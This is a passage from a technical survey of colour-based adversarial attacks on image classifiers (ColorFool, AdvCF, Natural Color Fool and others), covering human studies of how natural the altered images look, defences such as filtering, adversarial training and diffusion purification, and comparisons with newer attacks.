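For example, suppose the sky and the road each fill half the example photograph, with values of −40 and 0 in the b channel (blue to yellow), and the car is too small to matter. The average is −20. NCF draws the colour of a golden sunset for the sky (b = +40) and the colour of another grey road for the road (b = 0). The target average is then +20 and the spread is the same as before, so T is 1 in this one-channel case. The sky moves to (−40 + 20) + 20 = 0, which is grey, and the road moves to (0 + 20) + 20 = 40, which is the sunset's yellow.

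The b value of the car's red rises from about 45 to 85, so the car shifts towards orange even if NCF drew a white car from its library. Lightness can also change, because the matrix acts on all three channels.

### How NCF differs from ColorFool

Yuan and colleagues name three differences between NCF and ColorFool. NCF doesn't need the hand-picked list of sensitive categories that ColorFool uses. Its library guides its choice of colours, whereas ColorFool may give any colour to everything outside its list. ColorFool relies only on random trials, while NCF also uses a surrogate model's gradients.

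The sunset example weakens the second point, since a realistic palette doesn't guarantee a realistic colour for each object. Because NCF uses one formula for the whole picture, it also can't recolour a wall and leave the person in front of it untouched, which ColorFool can do. But a segmentation error alters the target palette only slightly and leaves no rims around people. The choice of segmentation model still affected success. Of the images made against ResNet-18, 66.7% fooled ResNet-50 with the best of three segmentation models and 61.1% with the worst.

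Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of NCF to see what each contributed. They generated the adversarial images to fool Inception-V3. Their success rates include pictures that the classifier already got wrong, so the first row is the starting point for comparison.

| Version of NCF | Inception-V3 | Transfer to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 19.2% | 7.5% |
| One random draw from the library | 27.3% | 24.2% |
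| Best of 50 draws | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Best of 50, with restarts | 66.1% | 39.1% |
| Best of 50, with neighbourhood search | 70.5% | 39.7% |
| Full attack | 83.8% | 47.7% |

Searching provides most of the gain on Inception-V3, but a single random draw provides about two fifths of the gain on ResNet-50. When Yuan and colleagues instead removed the library and searched only near the original colours, the transfer rate was 14.2%. Large colour changes therefore seem to account for much of NCF's transfer, as they probably do for the hue-saturation attack. In the same paper, NCF usually transferred better than the older colour attacks.

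### Related attacks that change lightness or detail

Some attacks in the same comparison tables mostly leave colour alone. *EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) trains a network to exaggerate fine detail in the lightness channel and keeps the original a and b channels. FilterFool, the attack in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, trains a network to imitate an ordinary photo filter, such as gamma correction, while changing the predicted label to one in a different group, so mistaking one breed of dog for another doesn't count. *ALA* uses gradients to bend a curve like AdvCF's, but applies it only to lightness and lets it fall as well as rise, so light areas can end up darker than areas that were originally darker.

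The table compares the three colour attacks in their standard versions.

| Attack | Search method | Access | Extra models or data | Limit on colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | Gradient steps on a grid of colours | White-box, then transfer | None | About 25 out of 255 per channel in RGB, or 0.06 of the scale per channel in CIELUV |
| cAdv | Gradient steps on colour hints and their locations | White-box, then transfer | Colourisation network | No fixed limit; lightness stays close to the original |
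| NCF | Random draws, then gradient steps on a matrix, with restarts | White-box on a surrogate, then transfer | Segmentation model and colour library | No fixed limit on pixels; the library sets the palette, and matrix entries may then move by 0.2 |

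## Do people find the images natural?

An unrestricted attack doesn't limit pixel changes, so it needs another check that its images look natural. Shamsabadi and colleagues used an automatic score for ColorFool. Other researchers asked people, but their studies disagree widely. In one study, people could barely tell cAdv's images from real photographs, while in another they were almost certain the images had been altered. Much of the difference comes from the questions the researchers asked.

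### Automatic scores

NIMA (neural image assessment) predicts the average rating out of 10 that people would give a photograph. It was trained on AVA, a collection of photographs rated by people, and it scores an image without comparing it to the original. Zhao and colleagues also attacked NIMA with AdvCF.

The table gives average NIMA scores for images made against ResNet-50. The scenes are the 3,000 photographs of private places from ColorFool's main test.

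| Images | Scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.02 | 5.23 |
| Basic Iterative Method (noise) | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| SparseFool (noise) | 4.99 | 4.97 |
| Hue-saturation attack | 5.05 | 4.80 |
| ColorFool-r (no colour limits) | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| ColorFool | 5.22 | 5.24 |

ColorFool's ImageNet images had a NIMA score of 5.24, and the originals scored 5.23. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't reduce perceived quality. But ColorFool-r scored just as high, and the hue-saturation attack's images scored slightly above the originals on scenes, even though the paper describes both attacks' colours as unrealistic. NIMA scores therefore can't show whether ColorFool's colour limits make its images look more natural.

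This is probably because NIMA predicts how much people will like a picture, and people can like a picture with implausible colours. A purple lawn, for example, may make a dull photograph more striking.

Faint noise can also fool NIMA. Zhao and colleagues' noise attacks on it succeeded on every photograph even when they could change each colour value by at most 1 out of 255. ColorFool doesn't target NIMA, so its scores don't come from such an attack. But NIMA evidently responds to patterns that people can't see. This may be why the Basic Iterative Method lost 0.35 points on ImageNet, although Shamsabadi and colleagues call its noise unnoticeable.

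### Which picture would you share?

For the AdvCF paper, Zhao and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine sharing a photograph on a social network. Each worker saw the original above two versions recoloured by different attacks, and chose the version that was more acceptable to share. Some screens were checks in which the two lower pictures were identical. For each photograph, Zhao and colleagues kept the answers of the ten workers who did best on these checks, leaving 262 of the 346 workers.

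The table shows how often workers chose the attack in each row over the attack in each column.

| | Over cAdv | Over ReColorAdv | Over AdvCF | Over ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | – | 55.7% | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 44.3% | – | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| AdvCF | 32.0% | 32.9% | – | 60.1% |
| ColorFool | 26.0% | 30.3% | 39.9% | – |

Workers preferred AdvCF to ColorFool 60.1% of the time, but they chose cAdv and ReColorAdv over AdvCF about twice as often as the reverse. They did so even though Zhao and colleagues had loosened the settings of cAdv and ReColorAdv to match AdvCF's transfer rates. The researchers set ReColorAdv's colour limit to 0.18 of the scale, three times the limit in its original paper. They gave cAdv colour hints from two clusters of colours instead of the four its designers preferred, which left more of the picture free to change.

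Zhao and colleagues think ReColorAdv did well because it restricts changes in colour more than changes in brightness, and people are more sensitive to colour changes. Its images tend to look like faded photographs. cAdv changes colours in patches. Workers preferred AdvCF to cAdv when AdvCF's colours happened to suit the objects, and preferred cAdv when AdvCF had given something an unnatural colour, which AdvCF can't prevent because it applies a single curve to the whole picture.

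The study used 222 of the 1,000 photographs, those for which all four attacks had produced an image that fooled a classifier other than the surrogate. Workers therefore compared successful attacks on the same photograph, which is fair in one respect, but the selection may have changed how the attacks looked. Photographs that are easy to attack need only mild recolouring, while images that transfer to other classifiers tend to have larger colour changes, so the selection could have favoured either milder or stronger changes.

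Zhao and colleagues had workers choose between two pictures because they considered it hard to judge the acceptability of one directly, but such a choice also can't show whether either picture is acceptable. The workers couldn't choose an unaltered photograph, so ColorFool's images might all have been good enough to share, or AdvCF's might all have been poor. The workers also saw the original, although Zhao and colleagues defend AdvCF on the grounds that people normally see such images without it.

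### Which picture is real?

To test cAdv, Bhattad and colleagues showed workers an adversarial image and an unaltered photograph together for three seconds, then asked which was realistic. They used 200 adversarial images for each attack, and at least ten people judged each pair. An attack's score is the share of times people chose its image as the realistic one, so 0.5 means they couldn't tell the two apart.

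| Attack | Share of times people chose the adversarial image |
|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method (noise) | 0.506 |
| Carlini-Wagner (noise) | 0.497 |
| cAdv, hints from one cluster | 0.427 |
| cAdv, two clusters | 0.437 |
| cAdv, four clusters | 0.473 |
| cAdv, eight clusters | 0.476 |

Bhattad and colleagues give 0.476 as cAdv's average and conclude that workers had a hard time telling its images from real ones. But 0.476 is the score of its best version, and the average across all four versions is 0.453. Keeping more of the original colours made the images more convincing but the attack somewhat less transferable.

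The scores are close to 0.5, but the small shortfall probably isn't due to chance, because each attack received about 6,000 judgements. People could pick out cAdv's images slightly more often than they would by guessing, which they couldn't do with noise.

In three seconds, people can notice a blue face but may miss an odd patch on a coat. Careless answers also push every score towards 0.5, which makes an attack look more natural than it is. Bhattad and colleagues discarded answers from workers who finished in under 30 seconds, which would remove only the most careless workers.

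Qiu and colleagues showed people faces altered by SemanticAdv, their attribute-editing attack, and faces altered by pixel noise. People judged the SemanticAdv faces reasonable-looking 39.14% of the time, compared with 30.27% for the noisy faces. Noise did much worse here than in the cAdv study, possibly because making a face match a particular other person takes stronger noise than changing the label of an ordinary photograph.

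### Has someone modified this picture?

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to give a statistically firmer answer. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and checked them in three ways:

1. Participants looked at five colour-blindness test images and identified the digit in each, or reported that there was none. One mistake disqualified them.
2. They read an explanation of common edits, then picked out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs.
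3. During the main task, they met six attention checks. Three were badly corrupted photographs that anyone should rate as modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two or more.

These checks removed many people. For the hue-saturation attack, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 participants and kept the ratings of 74. Seventeen failed the colour test although all had reported normal colour vision. Some of them never chose the "no digit" option, so they may have been inattentive rather than colour-blind.

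Each remaining participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images from one attack on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw the images one at a time, in random order and without the originals. Across six attacks, 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings.

To pass, an attack's images must have an average rating within 0.2 of the average for real photographs. Fazlija and colleagues based this tolerance on how much the ratings of real photographs vary between groups of people. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments. In the most variable experiment, a group's average rating for real photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, or about 0.18 either side of the midpoint.

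A study that uses an ordinary statistical test may fail to find a difference simply because it has too few participants. SCOOTER therefore uses an equivalence test, which assumes that the gap is larger than 0.2. An attack passes only if the ratings are strong enough evidence against that assumption.

None of the six attacks passed. They were the hue-saturation attack, cAdv, Natural Color Fool (NCF) and three attacks that use diffusion models to redraw the picture (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). All six started from the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs and attacked the same ResNet-50 classifier, which had adversarial training against noise of up to 4 out of 255.

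| Attack | Success rate | Average rating, real photographs | Average rating, adversarial images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-saturation attack | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

The smallest gap, AdvPP's, is still more than five times the tolerance. AdvPP and ACA also made participants less sure about the real photographs, whose average ratings fell to 0.59 and 0.72. Participants in those two experiments took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 to 19 in the others.

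The hue-saturation attack had the smallest gap of the three colour attacks, although it is the simplest. Fazlija and colleagues observed that it tended to tint images slightly grey, while cAdv added distinct patches and NCF often put strong colours across the whole image. But participants rated only images that had fooled the classifier. The hue-saturation attack's rating therefore comes from about 420 photographs, probably those that were easiest to attack, while NCF succeeded on more than 2,700. On the harder photographs, it might have needed more noticeable changes.

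Fazlija and colleagues conclude that a high success rate isn't associated with natural-looking images. Their table suggests a stronger conclusion, that more successful attacks tend to be easier to spot. NCF had the highest success rate and the largest gap, and AdvPP had the lowest success rate and the smallest gap. A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which they tested later, fits this pattern. It is a transfer attack that tries to change each picture as little as possible. Its gap was only 1.01, but it fooled the classifier on just 3.6% of the photographs, and it also failed the test. Seven attacks are too few to establish a rule, and those between the two extremes don't follow the pattern consistently.

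The choice of classifier probably made the images look worse. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool with small changes, so an attack may have to recolour a picture more strongly. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the colour attacks changed images more obviously than in the samples shown in the original papers. They suggest that the classifier may be responsible, or that the earlier researchers chose their best examples.

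### Can software replace the raters?

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 ($293) per attack. Fazlija and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, could rate the images instead of human participants for at most about $5. They adapted the participants' instructions for the model and had it rate all the original photographs and the 6,924 successful adversarial images, one at a time.

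GPT-4o ranked the three colour attacks in the same order as people did. Its average ratings were −0.91 for the hue-saturation attack, −1.41 for cAdv and −1.50 for NCF, and it rated 89% to 95% of the attacks' images negatively. It rated 96% of the real photographs positively.

GPT-4o did much worse on two of the diffusion attacks, rating only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's negatively. It gave AdvPP's images an average rating of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. A researcher could use GPT-4o to reject an obviously unnatural attack cheaply, but a good score wouldn't show that people would be fooled. Newer models may do better, but Fazlija and colleagues tested only GPT-4o.

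Older automatic measures were less reliable. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into an overall ranking, and NCF came first although people found its images the least natural. One of the eight, the Fréchet distance, compares the features a neural network extracts from the altered pictures with those it extracts from real ones. Lower scores are better, and NCF scored 147, the hue-saturation attack 1,329 and AdvPP 1,865.

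Differences in the number of images may explain much of this result. The Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, and each attack's set contained only its successful images. NCF had more than 2,700, the hue-saturation attack about 420 and AdvPP about 240. NCF may therefore have scored well partly because it fooled the classifier so often.

Measures that compare each altered picture with its original avoid this problem, but they didn't match people's ratings closely either. TOPIQ, the best of the 15 measures, had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings for the hue-saturation attack, where 1 would mean that both rank the pictures in the same order. The correlation was 0.13 for NCF and slightly below zero for cAdv.

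### Why the studies disagree

cAdv is the only attack that appears in all three studies of colour attacks, and its results were very different.

| Study | What people decided | What they saw | Result for cAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Which version is more acceptable to share? | Two altered versions below the original | Preferred to each of the other three attacks |
| Bhattad and colleagues | Which picture is realistic? | One altered and one unaltered picture, for three seconds | Chosen 43% to 48% of the time |
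| Fazlija and colleagues | How modified does this picture look? | One picture, with no time limit | Average rating of −1.67 |

The images also differed. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, while Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained one. Both used the four-cluster version of cAdv with 50 hints, so the attack's settings can't explain why it did so much worse in SCOOTER. The gap is probably due partly to the classifier and partly to the task.

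SCOOTER's participants were looking for edits. The study's title on Prolific was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and a leaderboard ranked people by how many pictures they rated correctly. The instructions told them to count Instagram filters, greyscale pictures and any unusual or unnatural colouring as modified. Participants who recognised a tasteful filter were supposed to rate the picture negatively, even if it looked ordinary for social media.

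SCOOTER is therefore a stricter test than whether an image would seem suspicious to someone who isn't expecting an attack. A person scrolling through holiday photographs has no reason to check each one for tampering, and may see so many filters that another one wouldn't seem suspicious. But SCOOTER's participants didn't distrust everything, since they rated the real photographs as "probably real" on average in most of the experiments.

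The most relevant study depends on the attacker's goal. The sharing question is most relevant to someone who recolours their own photograph to defeat scene recognition, although they would also want to know whether any of the versions is good enough. SCOOTER is more relevant to someone trying to get a picture past a moderator who checks for tampering.

None of the three tasks asked people to name the object in the picture. SCOOTER's ratings therefore test only one of the two conditions about people in Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. The other is that people give the altered picture the same label as the original. Changing the colour of a car or a chair shouldn't change its label, but the label is more likely to change for objects that people identify partly by colour, such as lemons and limes.

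### What can be inferred about ColorFool and AdvCF

Fazlija and colleagues didn't test ColorFool or AdvCF, but they did test cAdv, which workers in the AdvCF study preferred to both by a wide margin. cAdv's gap in SCOOTER was about 13 times the tolerance, so ColorFool and AdvCF would probably both fail the same test against the same classifier. In addition, AdvCF works by applying a photo filter, which counts as a modification under SCOOTER's instructions.

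It is much less clear where ColorFool and AdvCF would rank in SCOOTER, because people may find the picture they prefer easier to identify as altered. The hue-saturation attack had a smaller gap than cAdv, perhaps because people can mistake an even tint over a whole picture for odd lighting, but not a patch of colour. AdvCF also applies one rule to the whole picture, so it might do better than cAdv in SCOOTER despite losing to it in the sharing study. Visible edges between regions might lower ColorFool's rank, while natural skin tones might raise it.

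Images from both attacks might look more natural against a classifier without adversarial training. This is especially likely for ColorFool, which tries the faintest colour changes first and so could make only quite mild changes when the classifier is easy to fool. Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings only for attacks on the adversarially trained model.

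## Do image filters and adversarial training stop these attacks?

Simple image filters remove much of the noise that ordinary attacks add, but they leave most of a broad colour change in place. Training a classifier on noisy pictures also does little to protect it from recoloured ones. Converting pictures to greyscale works better, at least against attackers who don't expect it.

How well a defence works depends partly on whether the attacker adapts to it. A non-adaptive attacker makes images that fool an undefended model, and the defender filters them afterwards. An adaptive attacker targets the model and its defence together, for example by calculating gradients through the filter. Zhao and colleagues note that filters had already proved weak against adaptive noise attacks, which left adversarial training as the only promising defence.

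### Why filters remove noise but not colour

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested ColorFool against three common filters:

- Requantisation reduces the number of shades in each colour channel. With 3 bits per channel there are eight shades, about 36 apart. An intensity of 100 becomes 109, and so does anything from 92 to 108, so noise of up to 8 disappears. If an attack raises a whole wall from 100 to 140, the wall comes out at 146.
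- Median filtering replaces each intensity with the middle value in its neighbourhood. One bright speck on an even wall vanishes, because the pixels around it outnumber it. If the whole wall has changed, the middle value is the new colour.
- JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks and describes each one as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It stores the fine patterns least precisely, which wipes out much of the noise. A uniform colour shift changes only a block's average colour, which JPEG keeps fairly well.

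Requantisation doesn't catch every attack, since a small change can still push an intensity over the border between two shades. But even ordinary rounding removes some noise, because attack programs calculate with fractions and image files store whole numbers. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rounding alone defeated about 38% of images from AutoAttack, a standard set of noise attacks. ColorFool doesn't have this weakness, because it rounds each recoloured picture to whole numbers as it makes it.

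For each attack, Shamsabadi and colleagues reported the success rate after the filter that reduced it most. The colour attacks still fooled the classifier more than 60% of the time on every dataset and model. The filters restored the original label for around 70% of the images from DeepFool and SparseFool, the two weakest noise attacks in this test.

### Using filters to detect an attack

A defender can also use a filter to detect attacks. If compressing a picture greatly changes the classifier's confidence in its labels, someone may have tampered with the picture. Shamsabadi and colleagues summed the changes in confidence across all labels and flagged a picture if the total exceeded a threshold. For each filter setting, they chose a threshold that flagged 5% of unaltered training pictures.

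The table shows how many images escaped detection when they used all the filters on the private scenes, with ResNet-50 as the classifier.

| Attack | Undetected |
|---|---|
| ColorFool | 75% |
| Hue-saturation attack | 73% |
| ColorFool-r (no colour limits) | 72% |
| Translation-invariant Basic Iterative Method | 19% |
| SparseFool | 11% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 5% |
| DeepFool | 1% |

The detector caught 25% of ColorFool images, but that figure may overstate its usefulness. The test used 14 filter settings, each with a 5% false alarm rate. If one alarm was enough to flag an image, the combined detector would have flagged more than 5% of clean images, and it may have flagged some of the ColorFool images for reasons unrelated to the attack.

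Shamsabadi and colleagues think the colour attacks get past these defences because their changes vary slowly across the picture, while noise varies from pixel to pixel. The size of the changes probably matters too, since a large shift can survive rounding that would erase a small one.

None of the attacks was designed to avoid the alarm. An attacker who could query the defended system could use ColorFool against it without redesigning the attack, because ColorFool needs only the system's final output. It would try recolourings until one changed the label after filtering. Those images would probably have stronger colours, so a filter might still make the attack easier for people to notice.

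### What greyscale conversion removes, and what it costs

Zhao and colleagues tested AdvCF and other attacks against JPEG compression, median filtering, random resizing with padding, and conversion to greyscale. They made images to fool Inception-V3 and measured how many still fooled another classifier, such as ResNet-50, after each change. AdvCF was the most successful attack overall. JPEG compression and median filtering weakened the two noise attacks most. Greyscale conversion was the most damaging change for the colour attacks.

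Greyscale conversion doesn't necessarily undo a recolouring, because the original and new colours can become different greys. The usual formula for the grey value is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. The red pixel (200, 30, 30) becomes a grey of about 81, but after a hue shift to (30, 200, 30) it becomes about 130. The hue-saturation attack can therefore change the contrast of the greyscale image. ColorFool and cAdv keep lightness nearly constant, so they should have much less effect after conversion.

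ReColorAdv survived greyscale conversion best of the four colour attacks tested. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because it changes brightness more than colour.

Converting pictures to greyscale also removes colour that the classifier uses. A lemon and a lime can look very similar in grey, and so can two species of bird that differ mainly in plumage. A classifier trained on colour photographs may also do worse because grey ones are unfamiliar. Retraining it on greyscale pictures would help with the unfamiliarity but wouldn't restore the missing colour. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which common filters barely affected accuracy on unaltered pictures, but they give no such figure for greyscale, so their test doesn't show whether the protection is worth the loss in accuracy. That loss is probably small for a system that recognises furniture and large for one that grades fruit.

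An attacker can also easily plan around greyscale conversion. An AdvCF attacker could include the conversion in the gradient calculation and search for curves that change brightness. *ALA* already works mainly by changing lightness, which greyscale keeps. ColorFool would be harder to adapt because its formula doesn't change lightness.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the defender repeatedly attacks the model while it is learning. At each step, an attack alters the training pictures to increase the model's error, and the defender then adjusts the model to give the altered pictures their correct labels. The aim is to find model parameters that minimise the average of:

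max L(F(x′), y)

Here L is the model's error, y is the correct label, and the maximum covers every permitted altered version x′ of a picture. The model learns to handle only the kinds of change the defender permits.

Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked three versions of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The first had ordinary training, and the second used prototype conformity loss (PCL), which is meant to keep the classes well apart in the network's internal representation. The third combined PCL with adversarial training on noise from the Basic Iterative Method. They ran the attacks directly on each defended network, and the table gives the success rates.

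| Training | Basic Iterative Method | SparseFool | Hue-saturation attack | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 99.4% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| PCL | 56.0% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 100% |
| PCL and adversarial training | 50.0% | 69.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The defences nearly halved the success of the Basic Iterative Method but didn't help against ColorFool. They made the hue-saturation attack more successful, possibly because a network trained to ignore fine detail relies more on broad features such as colour.

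ColorFool's success rate was already so high that it could hardly have risen. The rate could also hide a partial benefit from the defence, because ColorFool strengthens its colour changes with each trial, and a network fooled only by much stronger changes would still count as fooled.

### Does robustness to noise carry over to colour?

Zhao and colleagues used adversarial training on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with noise of up to 8 out of 255 and the other with AdvCF images made using 64-piece curves and ε = 8. They then ran both attacks on each model, using that model's gradients. The table shows how many pictures each model classified correctly.

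| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.6% | 86.7% | 87.2% |
| Noise | 7.8% | 49.6% | 5.5% |
| AdvCF | 7.1% | 16.5% | 54.0% |

Each kind of training worked fairly well against its own attack and poorly against the other. Training on noise slightly raised accuracy under AdvCF, from 7.1% to 16.5%, but training on AdvCF gave no protection against noise. A defender who expects both attacks would need to train on both. Either kind of training alone lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by more than eight percentage points.

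The 54.0% also applies only to curves like those used in training. Accuracy fell when Zhao and colleagues allowed curves with more pieces or a larger ε. But they found that AdvCF generally needed stronger, and so perhaps more noticeable, colour changes to fool the model trained on its images.

### Training on several changes at once

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained classifiers on combinations of image changes. Their attack can alter hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate the picture, and add noise. Each change except the noise has one adjustable number, such as the angle of rotation, which the attack tunes with gradients within a fixed range.

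The order of the changes affects the resulting image. Suppose a pixel has an intensity of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.5 for contrast gives 0.9, while multiplying first gives 0.8. The attack learns an order by giving every change a weight at each position in the sequence and adjusting the weights to increase the classifier's error. Compared with random orders, learned orders raised the success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

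Hsiung and colleagues started from models already trained against noise, because training from scratch on so many changes was unstable. Training the ImageNet model took about three days on 64 GPUs. The table gives the accuracy of three versions of ResNet-50 when the attacker could choose the order of the changes. The composite models were trained with the changes in random order.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered pictures | Five changes, no noise | Five changes and noise |
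|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, composite | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, noise | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, composite | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Without added noise, the noise-trained models did worse than the ordinary ones, with 21.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 44.2%. This agrees with the hue-saturation result in the ColorFool test, but not with the small benefit that Zhao and colleagues found against AdvCF. The difference may arise because AdvCF's 64-piece curve can exaggerate slight differences between similar shades, which is closer to adding noise than a uniform hue shift is. The ordinary model's accuracy under AdvCF was also so low that noise training could hardly have made it worse.

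Composite training helps against the full set of changes, but on ImageNet it helps much less against colour changes alone. When the attack could alter only hue and saturation, the ordinary model classified 45.8% of pictures correctly, the noise-trained model 33.9% and the composite model 48.2%. Composite training therefore raised accuracy by 2.4 points under the colour attack but lowered it by 16.1 points on unaltered pictures. The composite model looks more robust if we count only the pictures that each model classified correctly before the attack. The attack fooled the composite model on about 20% of those pictures, compared with about 40% for the ordinary model and 46% for the noise-trained one.

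The hue-saturation attack in the SCOOTER study was much less effective against the noise-trained ResNet-50. This attack uses a different search method from Hsiung and colleagues' attack and may have allowed different ranges of hue and saturation, so neither result is a general estimate of how vulnerable noise-trained models are.

Hsiung and colleagues also re-ranked the top ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robustness to noise, using their own attack. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order, so a high noise ranking is a poor guide to how well a model handles recoloured pictures.

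The adversarial training didn't include region-by-region recolouring. ColorFool can shift the colours of a wall and a lawn in different directions, which no single change of hue and saturation can reproduce, so protection against attacks that make a single change might not extend to ColorFool.

### Defences against edited faces

Qiu and colleagues tested five defences against their attribute-editing attack, SemanticAdv. Three were filters: JPEG compression, blurring and feature squeezing, which simplifies a picture by methods such as requantisation. With the looser threshold for accepting two faces as the same person, both SemanticAdv and Carlini-Wagner noise still succeeded often after filtering. With the stricter one, SemanticAdv did slightly better than the noise. Filters that work against noise on ImageNet classifiers were less useful for face verification, even against noise.

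The fourth defence, AMI, identifies neurons in a face recogniser that respond to particular facial features and increases their influence. It flags a photograph if this changes the recogniser's prediction. Qiu and colleagues made the attack images using another network and then tested AMI on VGG-Face. AMI flagged 8% of the SemanticAdv images, 12% of the noisy ones and 10% of unaltered photographs, so it worked about as well as flagging one photograph in ten at random.

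The fifth was adversarial training. The defended model was right on 46.7% of images with noise from projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack, but on only 10% of SemanticAdv images. The gap suggests that robustness to noise also carries over poorly to edited faces, which differ from the originals in much more than colour.

### Purification with diffusion models

A newer defence uses a diffusion model to clean a picture before classification. The defender first adds random noise, which is meant to drown out the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model then removes all the noise together. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, write the first step as:

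x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here x is the submitted picture, ε is random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. More noise hides more of the attack but also more of the picture.

A broad colour change should survive the addition of random noise and its removal by a diffusion model better than faint adversarial noise does. Suppose the added noise typically moves each pixel by 50 levels. Over a wall of 10,000 pixels, it mostly cancels out and moves the average by only about 0.5 levels. If an attacker has shifted the whole wall by 40 levels, the diffusion model still receives a clearly recoloured wall, and it will probably keep the new colour unless that colour looks implausible.

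Amerehi and Healy tested attacks that alter an image's coarse and fine patterns. On two transformer-based classifiers, ViT-B and Swin-B, the attacks mostly changed the coarse and medium patterns, yet purification still restored much of the accuracy. An attack therefore can't defeat purification just by making changes that vary slowly across the image. However, these attacks kept their changes small, unlike ColorFool or AdvCF.

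Purification also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures by an average of 8.62% for ResNet-50, 5.60% for ViT-B and 6.79% for Swin-B. A defender has to accept this loss because they don't know in advance which pictures an attacker has changed, so they must purify all of them.

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) compares purifiers on ImageNet and on a recoloured version of it. Recolouring reduced accuracy about twice as much with three diffusion purifiers as with MAEP, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion. These colours weren't chosen to fool a classifier, so colours chosen by an attacker might reduce accuracy further.

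Purification seems to do little to stop attacks that produce realistic images. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) reports that DiffPure, a widely used diffusion purifier, noticeably weakened the MI-FGSM noise attack. But AdvDiff, which generates its images with a diffusion model, succeeded more often after purification than before. A purifier has little to correct in an image that already looks realistic, and this may also be true of a plausible recolouring.

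Dai and colleagues designed their defence for generated images. It blurs away fine detail, then uses another diffusion model to add sharp detail back. Object shapes and broad colours remain, so a repainted wall would probably stay repainted. The defence might still help against ColorFool images that have only just crossed the classifier's decision boundary, since a small change could push them back.

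It is less clear how well adversarially trained transformers would resist these attacks. The ViT-B and Swin-B models that Amerehi and Healy used for comparison were adversarially trained to resist noise of up to 4/255. Such training gave convolutional networks little protection from colour changes, but transformers may use colour differently. A fair test would adapt the attacks to each model. For defences that use purification, it would also need to purify and classify each image several times, because purification adds random noise and a single success could be luck.

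## How do these attacks score as baselines against newer attacks on classifiers?

Researchers usually test a new attack on classifiers by transfer. In the main comparisons since 2022, every new attack transferred better on average than the colour attacks tested alongside it, beating the best of them by 15 to more than 40 percentage points. But the size of the lead depends partly on how the experimenters ran the older attacks and what they counted as a success.

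### Natural Color Fool against the earlier colour attacks

Yuan and colleagues compared NCF with five older colour attacks on 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet-style collection that Zhao and colleagues used for AdvCF. They generated adversarial images using four surrogate models and tested each set on eight other models. NCF fooled those models 54.5% of the time on average, 15 percentage points more than the hue-saturation attack and 33 more than ACE.

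These rates include the 11.6% of pictures that the models got wrong before any attack. ACE scored 21.6%, so it added only about ten points. On DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, it added fewer than four points.

NCF, however, fooled the surrogates themselves less often than cAdv and ACE did. Its success rate was 83.8% to 93.3%, compared with at least 99.8% for cAdv and at least 96.9% for ACE.

"SAE" in this comparison, and in the later papers on TRAIL and APA, refers to the hue-saturation attack of Hosseini and Poovendran. Yuan and colleagues also mention "SemanticAdv" in their survey of earlier work and describe the attribute-editing attack on faces, but they cite a paper about a T-shirt that hides its wearer from person detectors. None of the comparisons in this section includes the attribute-editing attack.

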